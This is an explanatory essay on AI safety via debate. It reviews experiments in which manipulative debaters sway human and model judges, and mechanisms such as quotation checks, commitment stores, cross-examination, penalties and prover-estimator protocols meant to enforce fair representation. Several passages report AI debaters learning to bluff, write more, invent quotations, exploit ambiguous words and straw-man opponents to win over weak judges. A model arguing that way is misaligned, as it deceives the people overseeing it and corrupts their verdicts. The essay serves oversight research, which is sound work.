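Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested human judges on AI debates in which one debater argued manipulatively, and reported the results in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Language models debated four short detective stories. In one story, a high school's star quarterback vanishes the day before an important game because his mother, afraid he will get hurt, has locked him in the TV room. One debater accused the mother and the other accused the quarterback himself.

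Each debate had six turns, in which the debaters presented the facts, made their accusations and then answered each other. They could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any. In four debates, one for each story, both sides argued normally. In the other 64, one side used a manipulative style. It planted a favourable idea early for the judge to hold on to (anchoring), wrote more, used professional-sounding jargon or committed fallacies. The manipulative side accused the real culprit as often as it accused the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

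The 369 participants each judged one debate. They earned a bonus for naming the culprit and had to spend a minimum time on each turn, which should have made them more careful than Bizer's readers in the distant state.

The style still affected them. The first speaker won 67% of the verdicts when it used the manipulative style and 50% when its opponent did. Half of that gap is the average shift towards whichever side was manipulative. Liu and colleagues estimate the shift with a statistical model:

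Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

Here α is how much the judges favour the first speaker when neither side is manipulative, β is how much the manipulative style sways them, and σ turns the result into a probability. The estimate is 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), or about one verdict in twelve.

The results for individual styles are much less clear. Greater length moved verdicts by 11.1 points, fallacies moved them by 7.1, and anchoring and jargon fell in between. None of the four estimates is statistically significant (the interval for fallacies runs from −3.9 to 18.0), and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The plan gave each style only about eighty judges, too few to estimate an effect of this size precisely. The fallacy condition also included six fallacies besides the straw man, such as false dilemmas and hasty generalisations. The study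 therefore shows that manipulative argument can sway human judges, but it doesn't show that straw men do.

The 8.6 points probably overstate what a debater could gain from a distortion that its opponent has time to answer. To create a manipulative debate, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's arguments and rebuttals, and left the other side's turns as they were in the normal debate. This keeps the comparison clean, but the other side never answered the manipulation. In the city centre debate, it would be as if B told the judge that A wanted to ban all cars, and A then read out a rebuttal prepared for a different speech. A real opponent could have pointed out the distortion. The experiment is a better guide to distortions in the last turn, which nobody can answer anyway.

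The researchers also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six language models judged each one, and the researchers regenerated any manipulative debate unless at least one model moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away. The participants therefore read manipulations that had already worked on a model, which makes the effect larger than it would be for manipulative arguments in general. But training a debater with a model judge also selects arguments that work on a model, so the experiment is informative about such training because the selected arguments also worked on people.

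Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use, so the study does not show how often debaters would adopt them unprompted. The previous section's experiments suggest that some would, since trained critics learned to write more and to bluff without being told to.

### Does noticing help?

After giving their verdicts, the participants answered questions about whether either side had argued in a biased way. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulative side, and 11% identified the style. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Those who identified the style had voted for the manipulative side 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

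Liu and colleagues suggest that noticing a manipulation may lead people to discount an argument, but they asked judges about bias only after the verdict. Someone who had just voted against a debater may have been readier to call that debater biased, in which case the vote would explain the noticing. The 30% also includes lucky guesses, since a person who suspected something had only two sides to choose from. Liu and colleagues deliberately asked afterwards, because asking earlier would have prompted people to look for bias. The results may therefore apply more to judges whom nobody has warned than to judges who know what to look for.

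Nearly half of the people who identified the manipulative side still voted for it. This could be the separation Younis described, in which readers disapprove of how a speaker argues but still think the speaker is right. The manipulative speaker was right in half of the manipulative debates, so ignoring the style would often have been the correct response.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of manipulation, but speaking order may not be the only cause. In each story, the same suspect's accuser always spoke first, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. In the debates on moral dilemmas described earlier, the model judge leaned towards the second speaker instead.

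Of the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. For example, the quarterback's mother says she found his packed lunch at home, although it is in his locker at school. A judge who remembers where the lunch is does not need to notice how the debaters argue.

### Human judges who changed their minds

A debate that is open to manipulation can still be better than no debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied whether debates correct false beliefs. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose the statement they believed, read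 a debate about it and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The two debaters wrote each round at the same time, so neither could reply to the other within a round.

For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, a setup called consultancy. The experiments had 507 participants in total, and the table gives the main results for human judges.

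| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Single adviser, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |

Debate helped people and a lone adviser did not, but the 16-point gain is partly due to a low starting point. With two statements to choose from, guessing gives 50%, so a group that starts at 41% can improve just by becoming less sure of its mistakes. The group with the adviser started ten points higher and had less room to improve this way. Comparing the groups' final scores is safer, and puts debate about nine points ahead. Judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than two times in five. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit transferred to related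 questions, but that gain was not statistically significant.

Model judges benefited less reliably. In tests without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% correct after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just misses significance. Both already knew most of the answers, so a debate had more chances to mislead them than to correct them. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar models, a lone dissenter gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one, even when the judge with the right answer had been more confident. In panels of different models, the pattern was reversed.

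These figures do not conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who asked whether one side can gain by arguing manipulatively. Carro and colleagues asked whether a debate between equally matched opponents leaves people better informed. Debate could do that and still reward manipulation. It could even lose its advantage over a single adviser if both debaters learned to manipulate, but neither study tested that.

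### Judges who check and judges who take the critic's word

Model judges may notice misrepresentation unevenly, because some check what a critic says and others just repeat it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found this pattern in programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree, unlike most of the critics described so far, and was not trained to win.

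The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, compared with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. The measure is macro-F1, which averages the judge's separate scores on right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
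|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

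In the last two rows, the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic's objection. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as treating the objection as testimony to summarise. The critics in those rows were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had little to learn from them. Five pairings are too few to separate these two explanations, or to rule out that stronger judges simply do better at everything. A simpler prompt for the judge also halved the first gain, to 7.3 points.

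Later exchanges added almost nothing. Where the critic helped, judges who saw only its opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This matters for misrepresentation because the misrepresented side would need a later turn to correct the record. But these critics had little reason to distort anything, and when they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing objections. A rebuttal could help more against a critic that bluffs, as it did in Google DeepMind's experiment, at least with the weakened judge.

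### Can model judges spot a straw man?

A judge who tests a critic's objection to a program also, in effect, tests whether the critic described the program correctly, because the program is the opponent's whole position. In a debate about the city centre, the judge has to check the objection and the description separately. B's figure for travel times could be accurate even if B misdescribed A's proposal, so a judge who verified every figure could still miss the straw man.

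No study appears to have measured how often model judges catch straw men in debates, and the evidence is indirect. Before showing fallacious debates to people, Liu and colleagues regenerated any that had not changed the verdict of at least one of their six models, so their results do not measure how often the models would resist an ordinary straw man. In Elasky and colleagues' last two pairings, the judges accepted the critic's claims about a program they could have tested, which gives little reason to expect them to check the critic's summary against the proposer's text. de Wynter and Yuan (2026) raise a related doubt in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. Language models can keep up a convincing dialogue, but it is unclear whether they understand it.

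Asking a model to name the fallacy in isolated passages would not show whether it notices misrepresentation because, as Stevens points out, a straw man can be identified only by comparing it with the original. A model that saw B's speech alone could respond only to signs such as exaggeration, so it would miss a mild distortion and might object to an accurate report of an extreme view.

Younis's exchanges suggest a better test. Researchers could give model judges three versions of the same debate, one with an accurate restatement of the opponent's view, one with a distorted restatement and one with no restatement. They could then record the verdict and whether the judge can point to the sentence that changed. Whoever writes the distortion knows where it is, so researchers could check whether the judge found it even if the dispute had no known correct answer.

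### Verdicts on questions of value

Carro and colleagues could measure a 16-point gain in accuracy only because one statement in each pair was true. If the same people read a debate about the city centre and many of them changed sides, the count of changed votes would not show whether the debate had corrected or fooled them. The result gives some reason to hope that debate will settle the factual parts of such a question, such as whether air pollution exceeds the legal limit, but for the other parts nobody can say what a gain in accuracy would be.

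Elasky and colleagues' finding has a similar limit. They chose programming and puzzles because the answers can be checked, and they only hypothesize that critics might help in less clear-cut subjects.

The shift that Liu and colleagues measured could also be tested on a question that has no culprit. Researchers could have A and B debate the closure, give one of them a manipulative style, and see whether the verdicts move towards that side. The effect would probably be at least as large, because the best judges of the detective stories relied on physical evidence, and a question of value offers less of it. But this is only a guess, and people may hold on to their values more firmly than to a theory about a missing quarterback.

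The older experiments come closest to questions of value, although none involved an AI. Voters choosing a candidate can't check their choice against a known correct answer, and neither can donors choosing between a charity that helps one identifiable person and a charity whose beneficiaries they will never know. Younis chose charitable giving partly because people are willing to change their minds about it, and thinks that more polarising subjects could produce different results. Van Eemeren and colleagues' experiment on taboos also suggests this, because people's own views affected what they found reasonable.

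## Which mechanisms could enforce fair representation, and what would each miss?

On questions of value, designers have a better chance of enforcing fair representation than of enforcing correct answers. A reader can check in the transcript whether A offered disabled drivers an exemption, but has no way to check whether a judge was right to close the city centre. Checking B's account against the transcript is harder for some conditions of the fair-representation standard than for others.

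| What the standard asks of B | What a referee has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Attribute only claims that A made | Find the sentence of A's behind each claim |
| 2. Keep A's scope, strength and qualifications | Compare the two versions and notice what is missing |
| 3. Read gaps and ambiguities in the way that best fits A's words | Decide which readings A's words allow |
| 4. Label improvements as B's own | Look for better arguments credited to A that A never gave |
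| 5. Not present one refutation as the refutation of the whole case | List A's reasons and see which of them B has answered |

A program can search for a sentence, but deciding which readings A's words allow takes someone who understands the dispute, and two careful readers may still disagree.

### Checking quotations by machine

A program that searched the transcript would have caught the quotations that Google DeepMind's critic invented. Two earlier studies of debate used programs like this, but to check quotations from a story, not from an opponent.

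In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation. The interface highlighted the quotations so the judge knew they were genuine, and also listed them in story order. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser. The adviser could also use certified quotations, so the difference measures the value of having an opponent and gives little evidence about the value of checking quotations.

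In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story. They used a program to label each quotation "verified" if it matched the story exactly and "unverified" if it did not, and told the judge to trust only verified ones. When debaters could not quote, model judges got fewer answers right, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges did best when debaters could use only quotations.

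The labels may also have affected which arguments won. When Khan and colleagues had a debater write several drafts and kept the one a model found most persuasive, the chosen arguments contained more verified quotations. Google DeepMind's critic learned to invent quotations when it faced a weak judge that had to look them up for itself. The two experiments differ in many ways, and Khan and colleagues selected among drafts without training the debaters, but the contrast suggests that visible labels can give debaters an advantage for quoting accurately.

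In the city centre debate, the program would search A's turns for any words that B puts in quotation marks and attributes to A. The judge can already read A's turns, so the program would only save the judge from searching them. Labelling quotations as verified or unverified might not be enough, because Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Sending B's turn back for correction before the judge reads it would be safer. The search should ignore capitals and punctuation, since an honest debater may misplace a comma, but it should not ignore a missing word, which can reverse the meaning.

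B can avoid the check by leaving out quotation marks, since a claim such as "A wants to ban all cars" then contains no quotation to match. To close this gap, designers could require B to attach a quotation to every claim that B attributes to A, and could leave those quotations out of the word count so that accuracy does not reduce the space for objections. B could still mislead by quoting selectively. If A says, "I would never ban cars from the centre at weekends," B can quote "ban cars from the centre" and pass the check. Showing the judge the whole sentence exposes the omission, but it does not prevent a weak man, because B can quote the weak argument in full.

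Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence, because otherwise a debater with the wrong answer can make up a rival story. Debaters can always give the judge verified quotations from their opponent, even on questions of value, where much of what matters can't be presented as verified evidence.

### Keeping a list of commitments

A commitment store is a list of what each party has asserted, granted or withdrawn. Charles Hamblin introduced it in 1970 as part of a formal model of dialogue, and Walton and Krabbe developed it further in the 1990s. It suits Walton's account of the straw man, which also rests on commitments. Here are the lists after each of three moves.

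| Move | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A proposes the closure and gives two reasons | Close the centre to private cars on weekdays; exempt residents and disabled drivers; the air breaks the legal limit; the streets would be safer | Empty |
| B says that cleaner buses would bring the air within the limit, and asks who counts as a resident | Unchanged | Cleaner buses would bring the air within the limit |
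| A answers that residents are people whose homes are in the closed area, and withdraws the claim about safety | As before, with "residents" defined and the claim about safety marked "withdrawn" | Unchanged |

B's question adds nothing to B's list, because someone who asks a question has not asserted anything.

Suppose B now says, "A would let anyone who lives in the city drive in, can't show that the streets would be safer, and hasn't answered my point about buses." A referee with the list can judge each part. The first claim is false, because A has defined residents more narrowly than B suggests. The second attacks an argument that A no longer uses, since A has given up the claim about safety. The third is accurate, because A has not replied to B's point about buses. The withdrawn claim stays on the list because B is entitled to say that A changed position.

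The list makes it easier to check attributions and qualifications, and it helps guard against the weak man. After the second move, B could not fairly have said there was no case for the closure, because the list included a safety claim that B had not addressed. After the third move, air pollution is the only reason left and B has replied to it, so A has to answer or lose the point.

The difficulty is deciding who writes the entries. If a model summarises each turn, its summary may contain a straw man, and the referee will then repeat the mistake in every later check. Copying A's own words into the list and using it as an index to the transcript is safer. But the list then omits what A has not said, such as the principle that connects polluted air with a closure. Walton and Krabbe call these unstated commitments "dark-side", and B cannot add one to A's list merely by claiming to have found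 it.

Debaters can also exploit the list. In some formal versions, a statement also enters the hearer's list unless the hearer objects at once. B could make twenty small claims in a turn and treat A's silence on nineteen as agreement. Designers can prevent this by counting only explicit acceptance. It is harder to stop debaters from staying vague, which gives their opponents little to attack. A list is also only as accurate as the wording of its entries, and would have attributed to Stevens's Susan her father's account of why she left her job.

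No one seems to have published a test of a commitment store with trained AI debaters. A debate of six short speeches may hardly need such a store, since the judge can reread the whole thing, but a longer debate would.

### Asking the opponent to approve the restatement

Under an assent rule, B must restate A's view before criticising it, and A must accept or correct the restatement. This formalises the first step of Rapoport's rules, the critic's restatement, without requiring A to be grateful for it. A is well placed to notice a lost exemption, a strained reading or an argument that A never made, so the rule covers the first four conditions of the standard. It does not cover the weak man, because A approves the restatement before hearing what B claims to have refuted.

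A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to reject an accurate restatement of its view, especially one that prepares a strong objection. When Beth Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people, the debater defending the wrong answer often pretended not to understand a question or complained that it was too vague to answer, and sometimes added a new question to take control of the discussion. The same tactics would work against a restatement. If B cannot object until A accepts B's restatement, A can use up the debate by never accepting it.

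Designers could let A refuse B's restatement only once. After refusing, A would have to write the restatement within the same word limit, and B would have to use it. A could then no longer block the debate, but could use the rewriting to escape B's objection, for instance by adding an exemption for couriers once B has mentioned them. A referee would have to compare the rewritten version with what A said at first. If it differs, B may answer the new proposal and tell the judge that A has changed it.

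An arrangement that takes less work uses A's refusal only to trigger a review. If A accepts B's restatement, the debate goes on. If A refuses, A must point to the sentence that B got wrong, and a referee decides whether A is right. The referee reads only disputed restatements, and A gains nothing by objecting without grounds, as long as the referee can recognize such objections.

A may also approve an unfair restatement. When both debaters are copies of one model, A may share B's misreading and approve it sincerely. A may also speak for people who are not in the debate. If supporters of the closure care most about the square being open to everyone, and A has never mentioned the square, A can truthfully approve a restatement that leaves out their main reason.

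### Putting questions to an earlier copy

Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues proposed cross-examination in 2020 because the dishonest debaters in their experiments kept exploiting ambiguous words. Their simplest example is a count of the primes up to 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a dishonest debater says there are five, claiming that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10.

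The debate can follow only one of these claims. If the honest debater attacks the claim about 0 to 5, the opponent lists 2, 3 and 5. If the honest debater attacks the one about 5 to 10, the opponent lists 5 and 7. Each answer is correct under some meaning of "between", and the judge never sees that the opponent has counted 5 twice.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of the opponent that was saved before the opponent knew which claim would be attacked.

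1. The honest debater asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.
2. If the copy answers no, only 7 is left, and the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two primes.
3. If the copy answers yes, both claims may be true, but they overlap at 5, so the honest debater attacks the step from three plus two to a total of five.
4. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

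The questioning takes place outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to show. Developers can easily rerun a saved copy of an AI debater. For human debaters, the group suggested forming teams of two and sending one member out of the room, but had not tried it.

Cross-examination could also expose a misrepresentation. Suppose A's plan exempts disabled drivers, but B argues that disabled people couldn't reach the hospital under it. A can ask an earlier copy of B whether the plan contains the exemption. If the copy answers yes, A shows the judge that answer beside B's argument, and if it answers no, A shows the judge the exemption. B can also ask a copy of A who counts as a resident before choosing an objection. Cross-examination therefore mainly serves the conditions on qualifications and ambiguity, and it lets a debater settle what a word means before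 the opponent knows which meaning will be convenient.

The evidence for cross-examination is limited to the group's experience and a theoretical argument. They worked with a small number of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble melts in water, and the method looked promising in several cases. In the complexity-theory analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions may be too long for the judge to read.

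The test for contradictions would still miss a debater that always distorts its opponent's view in the same way. Only a comparison with the transcript would catch that. A debater can also avoid committing to an answer by saying that a question is badly framed. The group answered that the debater should then be unable to rely on the claim at issue, since the opponent can show the judge the evasive reply.

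The method can also hurt an honest debater. If B asks several copies of A whether the closure would still be right if the air were just inside the legal limit, the copies may disagree because A's view does not settle the matter. Such gaps are common and reasonable in views on questions of value, but to the judge the disagreement would look like a contradiction. The group also worried that the training game might have no stable outcome, because cross-examination rewards debaters for agreeing with their own copies while remaining hard for the opponent to predict.

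### How large would a penalty have to be?

The mechanisms so far produce evidence of a misrepresentation, but somebody still has to act on it. Google DeepMind's judge usually could not, because it ruled only on the final answer. One of the prompts that Kenton and colleagues wrote offers a partial precedent. It tells the judge to treat a solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, and warns that the solver may cite results that don't exist. Under that rule, a solver with the right answer can lose because of how it argued, although the judge has some discretion over which results count as advanced.

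A similar rule could make B lose for misrepresenting A. But if B has the better case and misquotes A once, the judge would rule for the closure although the centre should stay open, and with no answer key, nobody could later tell that the ruling was wrong. It is better to separate the verdict from the penalty. The judge decides which case is stronger, and the judge or a separate referee reduces the reward of a debater that misrepresented its opponent.

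Whether the penalty works depends on four quantities. Let g be how much an undetected misrepresentation raises a debater's probability of winning, and let p be the penalty on the same scale, so that p = 0.5 subtracts half a win. Let d be the chance that the referee catches a misrepresentation, and f the chance that the referee penalises a fair debater.

A fair debater loses p with probability f, so its expected loss is fp. A debater that misrepresents its opponent gains g if nobody notices and loses p if somebody does, which gives an expected (1 − d)g − dp. This assumes that a distortion gains nothing once the referee has exposed it. Misrepresenting pays if (1 − d)g − dp is greater than −fp, which rearranges to

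g + fp > d(g + p).

It therefore stops being advantageous once d exceeds (g + fp)/(g + p). The table gives that threshold for some values. In most rows g is 0.086, the average shift towards the manipulative side that Liu and colleagues measured in their detective stories.

| Gain g | Penalty p | Wrong penalties f | Misrepresenting stops paying once d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.086 | 0.5 | 0 | 15% |
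| 0.086 | 0.5 | 5% | 19% |
| 0.086 | 0.5 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.086 | 0.1 | 0 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 38% |

These figures are only illustrative. Liu and colleagues measured several manipulative styles together, and nobody has measured g for a straw man in an AI debate. In Younis's experiments, distortion did not make the speaker significantly more persuasive, which would put g close to zero. But g could be much larger with a judge as weak as the weakened one Google DeepMind used.

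As the table shows, wrong penalties weaken the deterrent, because a debater that may be penalised even when it is fair has less to lose by being unfair. A harsher penalty does not solve this, because as p grows, the threshold falls towards f but never below it. The referee must therefore always catch misrepresentations at a higher rate than it penalises fair debaters. In Liu and colleagues' study, 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side after voting. With a gain of 0.086 and a penalty of 0.5, a 30% detection rate would deter misrepresentation only if the referee wrongly penalised fair debaters less than about 18% of the time. The 30% figure alone doesn't show that human judges could enforce such a penalty.

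Researchers could measure d and f before training begins, without an answer key, by planting distorted restatements in some fair debates and accurate ones in others, then counting how often the referee objects to each. The measured d would probably be too high, because a debater in training tries many kinds of distortion and will drift towards those the referee misses. The penalty has to deter each kind separately. A program can catch nearly all invented quotations with hardly any false alarms, but it is much harder to notice that B has reported A's right to clean air as a mere benefit. A referee can in principle check all five conditions of the standard, but the penalty deters breaches of each only as far as the referee can recognise them.

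In a zero-sum debate, A gains whatever B loses, so a penalty for distortion also gives A a reason to persuade the referee that B's accurate restatement was a distortion. Google DeepMind's solver learned to make accusations against the critic even though no penalty was involved. One remedy is to penalize A by the same amount if the referee finds no distortion. Another is to deduct the penalty from B's score without adding it to A's, but then the debate is no longer zero-sum, and many of the theoretical arguments for debate assume that it is.

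### Rules under which honesty is the best strategy

Some theorists have tried to design debates whose structure makes an honest debater win without anyone policing the speeches. Their main obstacle is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know an argument is wrong but neither can refute it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, so it loses under rules that require it to point to the flaw.

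*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, changes what the honest debater has to do. A, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and B, the estimator, estimates how probable each one is. A then picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether B's estimate for it is too high or too low. In each round, A earns a reward when B's new estimates differ from the earlier one in the direction A predicted. In the last round, a human judges the remaining sub-claim. B never has to find the false sub-claim. If one of a hundred sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which, B gives each a 1% chance of being false, and A cannot find one where that estimate is far wrong.

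The protocol has two guarantees. An honest prover with a suitable argument can win whatever the estimator does, and an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. A suitable argument must be stable. If every sub-claim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the overall conclusion changes must be at most ρε for some modest number ρ. A chain of a thousand steps that fails if any single step fails is unstable, and the protocol rejects it even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable where steps rest on imprecise human judgements. (A version of the paper from July 2026 corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.)

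Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) propose a stronger protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In the city centre debate, A might claim that most of the 99 cities that closed their centres to cars became safer, and say that 66 of them did. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 reports must be false, so B has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random, without examining all 66. If A says instead that 50 of the 99 became safer, a single false report would overturn the majority, and B would have only a one in fifty chance of picking it. B can then win immediately by showing that A's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

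Otherwise the report B chooses becomes the new claim for A to break down, until a human judge checks a single small claim. If B has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false sub-claim at each of three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, and about 300 runs would catch it 99% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. In the earlier protocol, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers.

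Both papers prove theorems about idealised debaters, and neither reports an experiment with trained models. They also address misrepresentation only indirectly. B can give probabilities, object to an argument's structure and choose sub-claims, so it has little occasion to describe A's view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the argument and counter-argument of the original proposal, so a judge would not hear the best case against the closure.

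A could still use "safer" ambiguously, to mean fewer deaths in one sub-claim and fewer collisions in another, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim would not notice. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, identify this weakness in prover-estimator debate and note that cross-examination avoids it. They hope future protocols will combine the two.

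Both guarantees also treat the human judge as an oracle, a source whose answers to each small question count as correct. The protocols can make the debaters reach the conclusion that those answers support, but they cannot correct the answers. Buhl and colleagues, who set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a system trained by debate is safe, expect random errors to cancel out during training. Systematic errors do not cancel out, and the team expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument. They suggest that debaters might block some kinds of claim that people tend to get systematically wrong. They also restrict their argument to research questions about AI and exclude questions that involve value judgements.

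Questions of value are difficult for these protocols even before the judge rules. Li and colleagues assume that the parties agree at the start on a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims, such as a majority vote. A and B may agree that the closure would clean the air and that drivers from the suburbs would lose eight minutes a day, but disagree about how to combine these facts. If they leave that to the judge, the judge has to answer "Does cleaner air outweigh eight minutes?" as one of the small questions at the end of the debate. A judge who has never thought that the drivers' time matters will say yes, and the protocol will treat that answer as correct.
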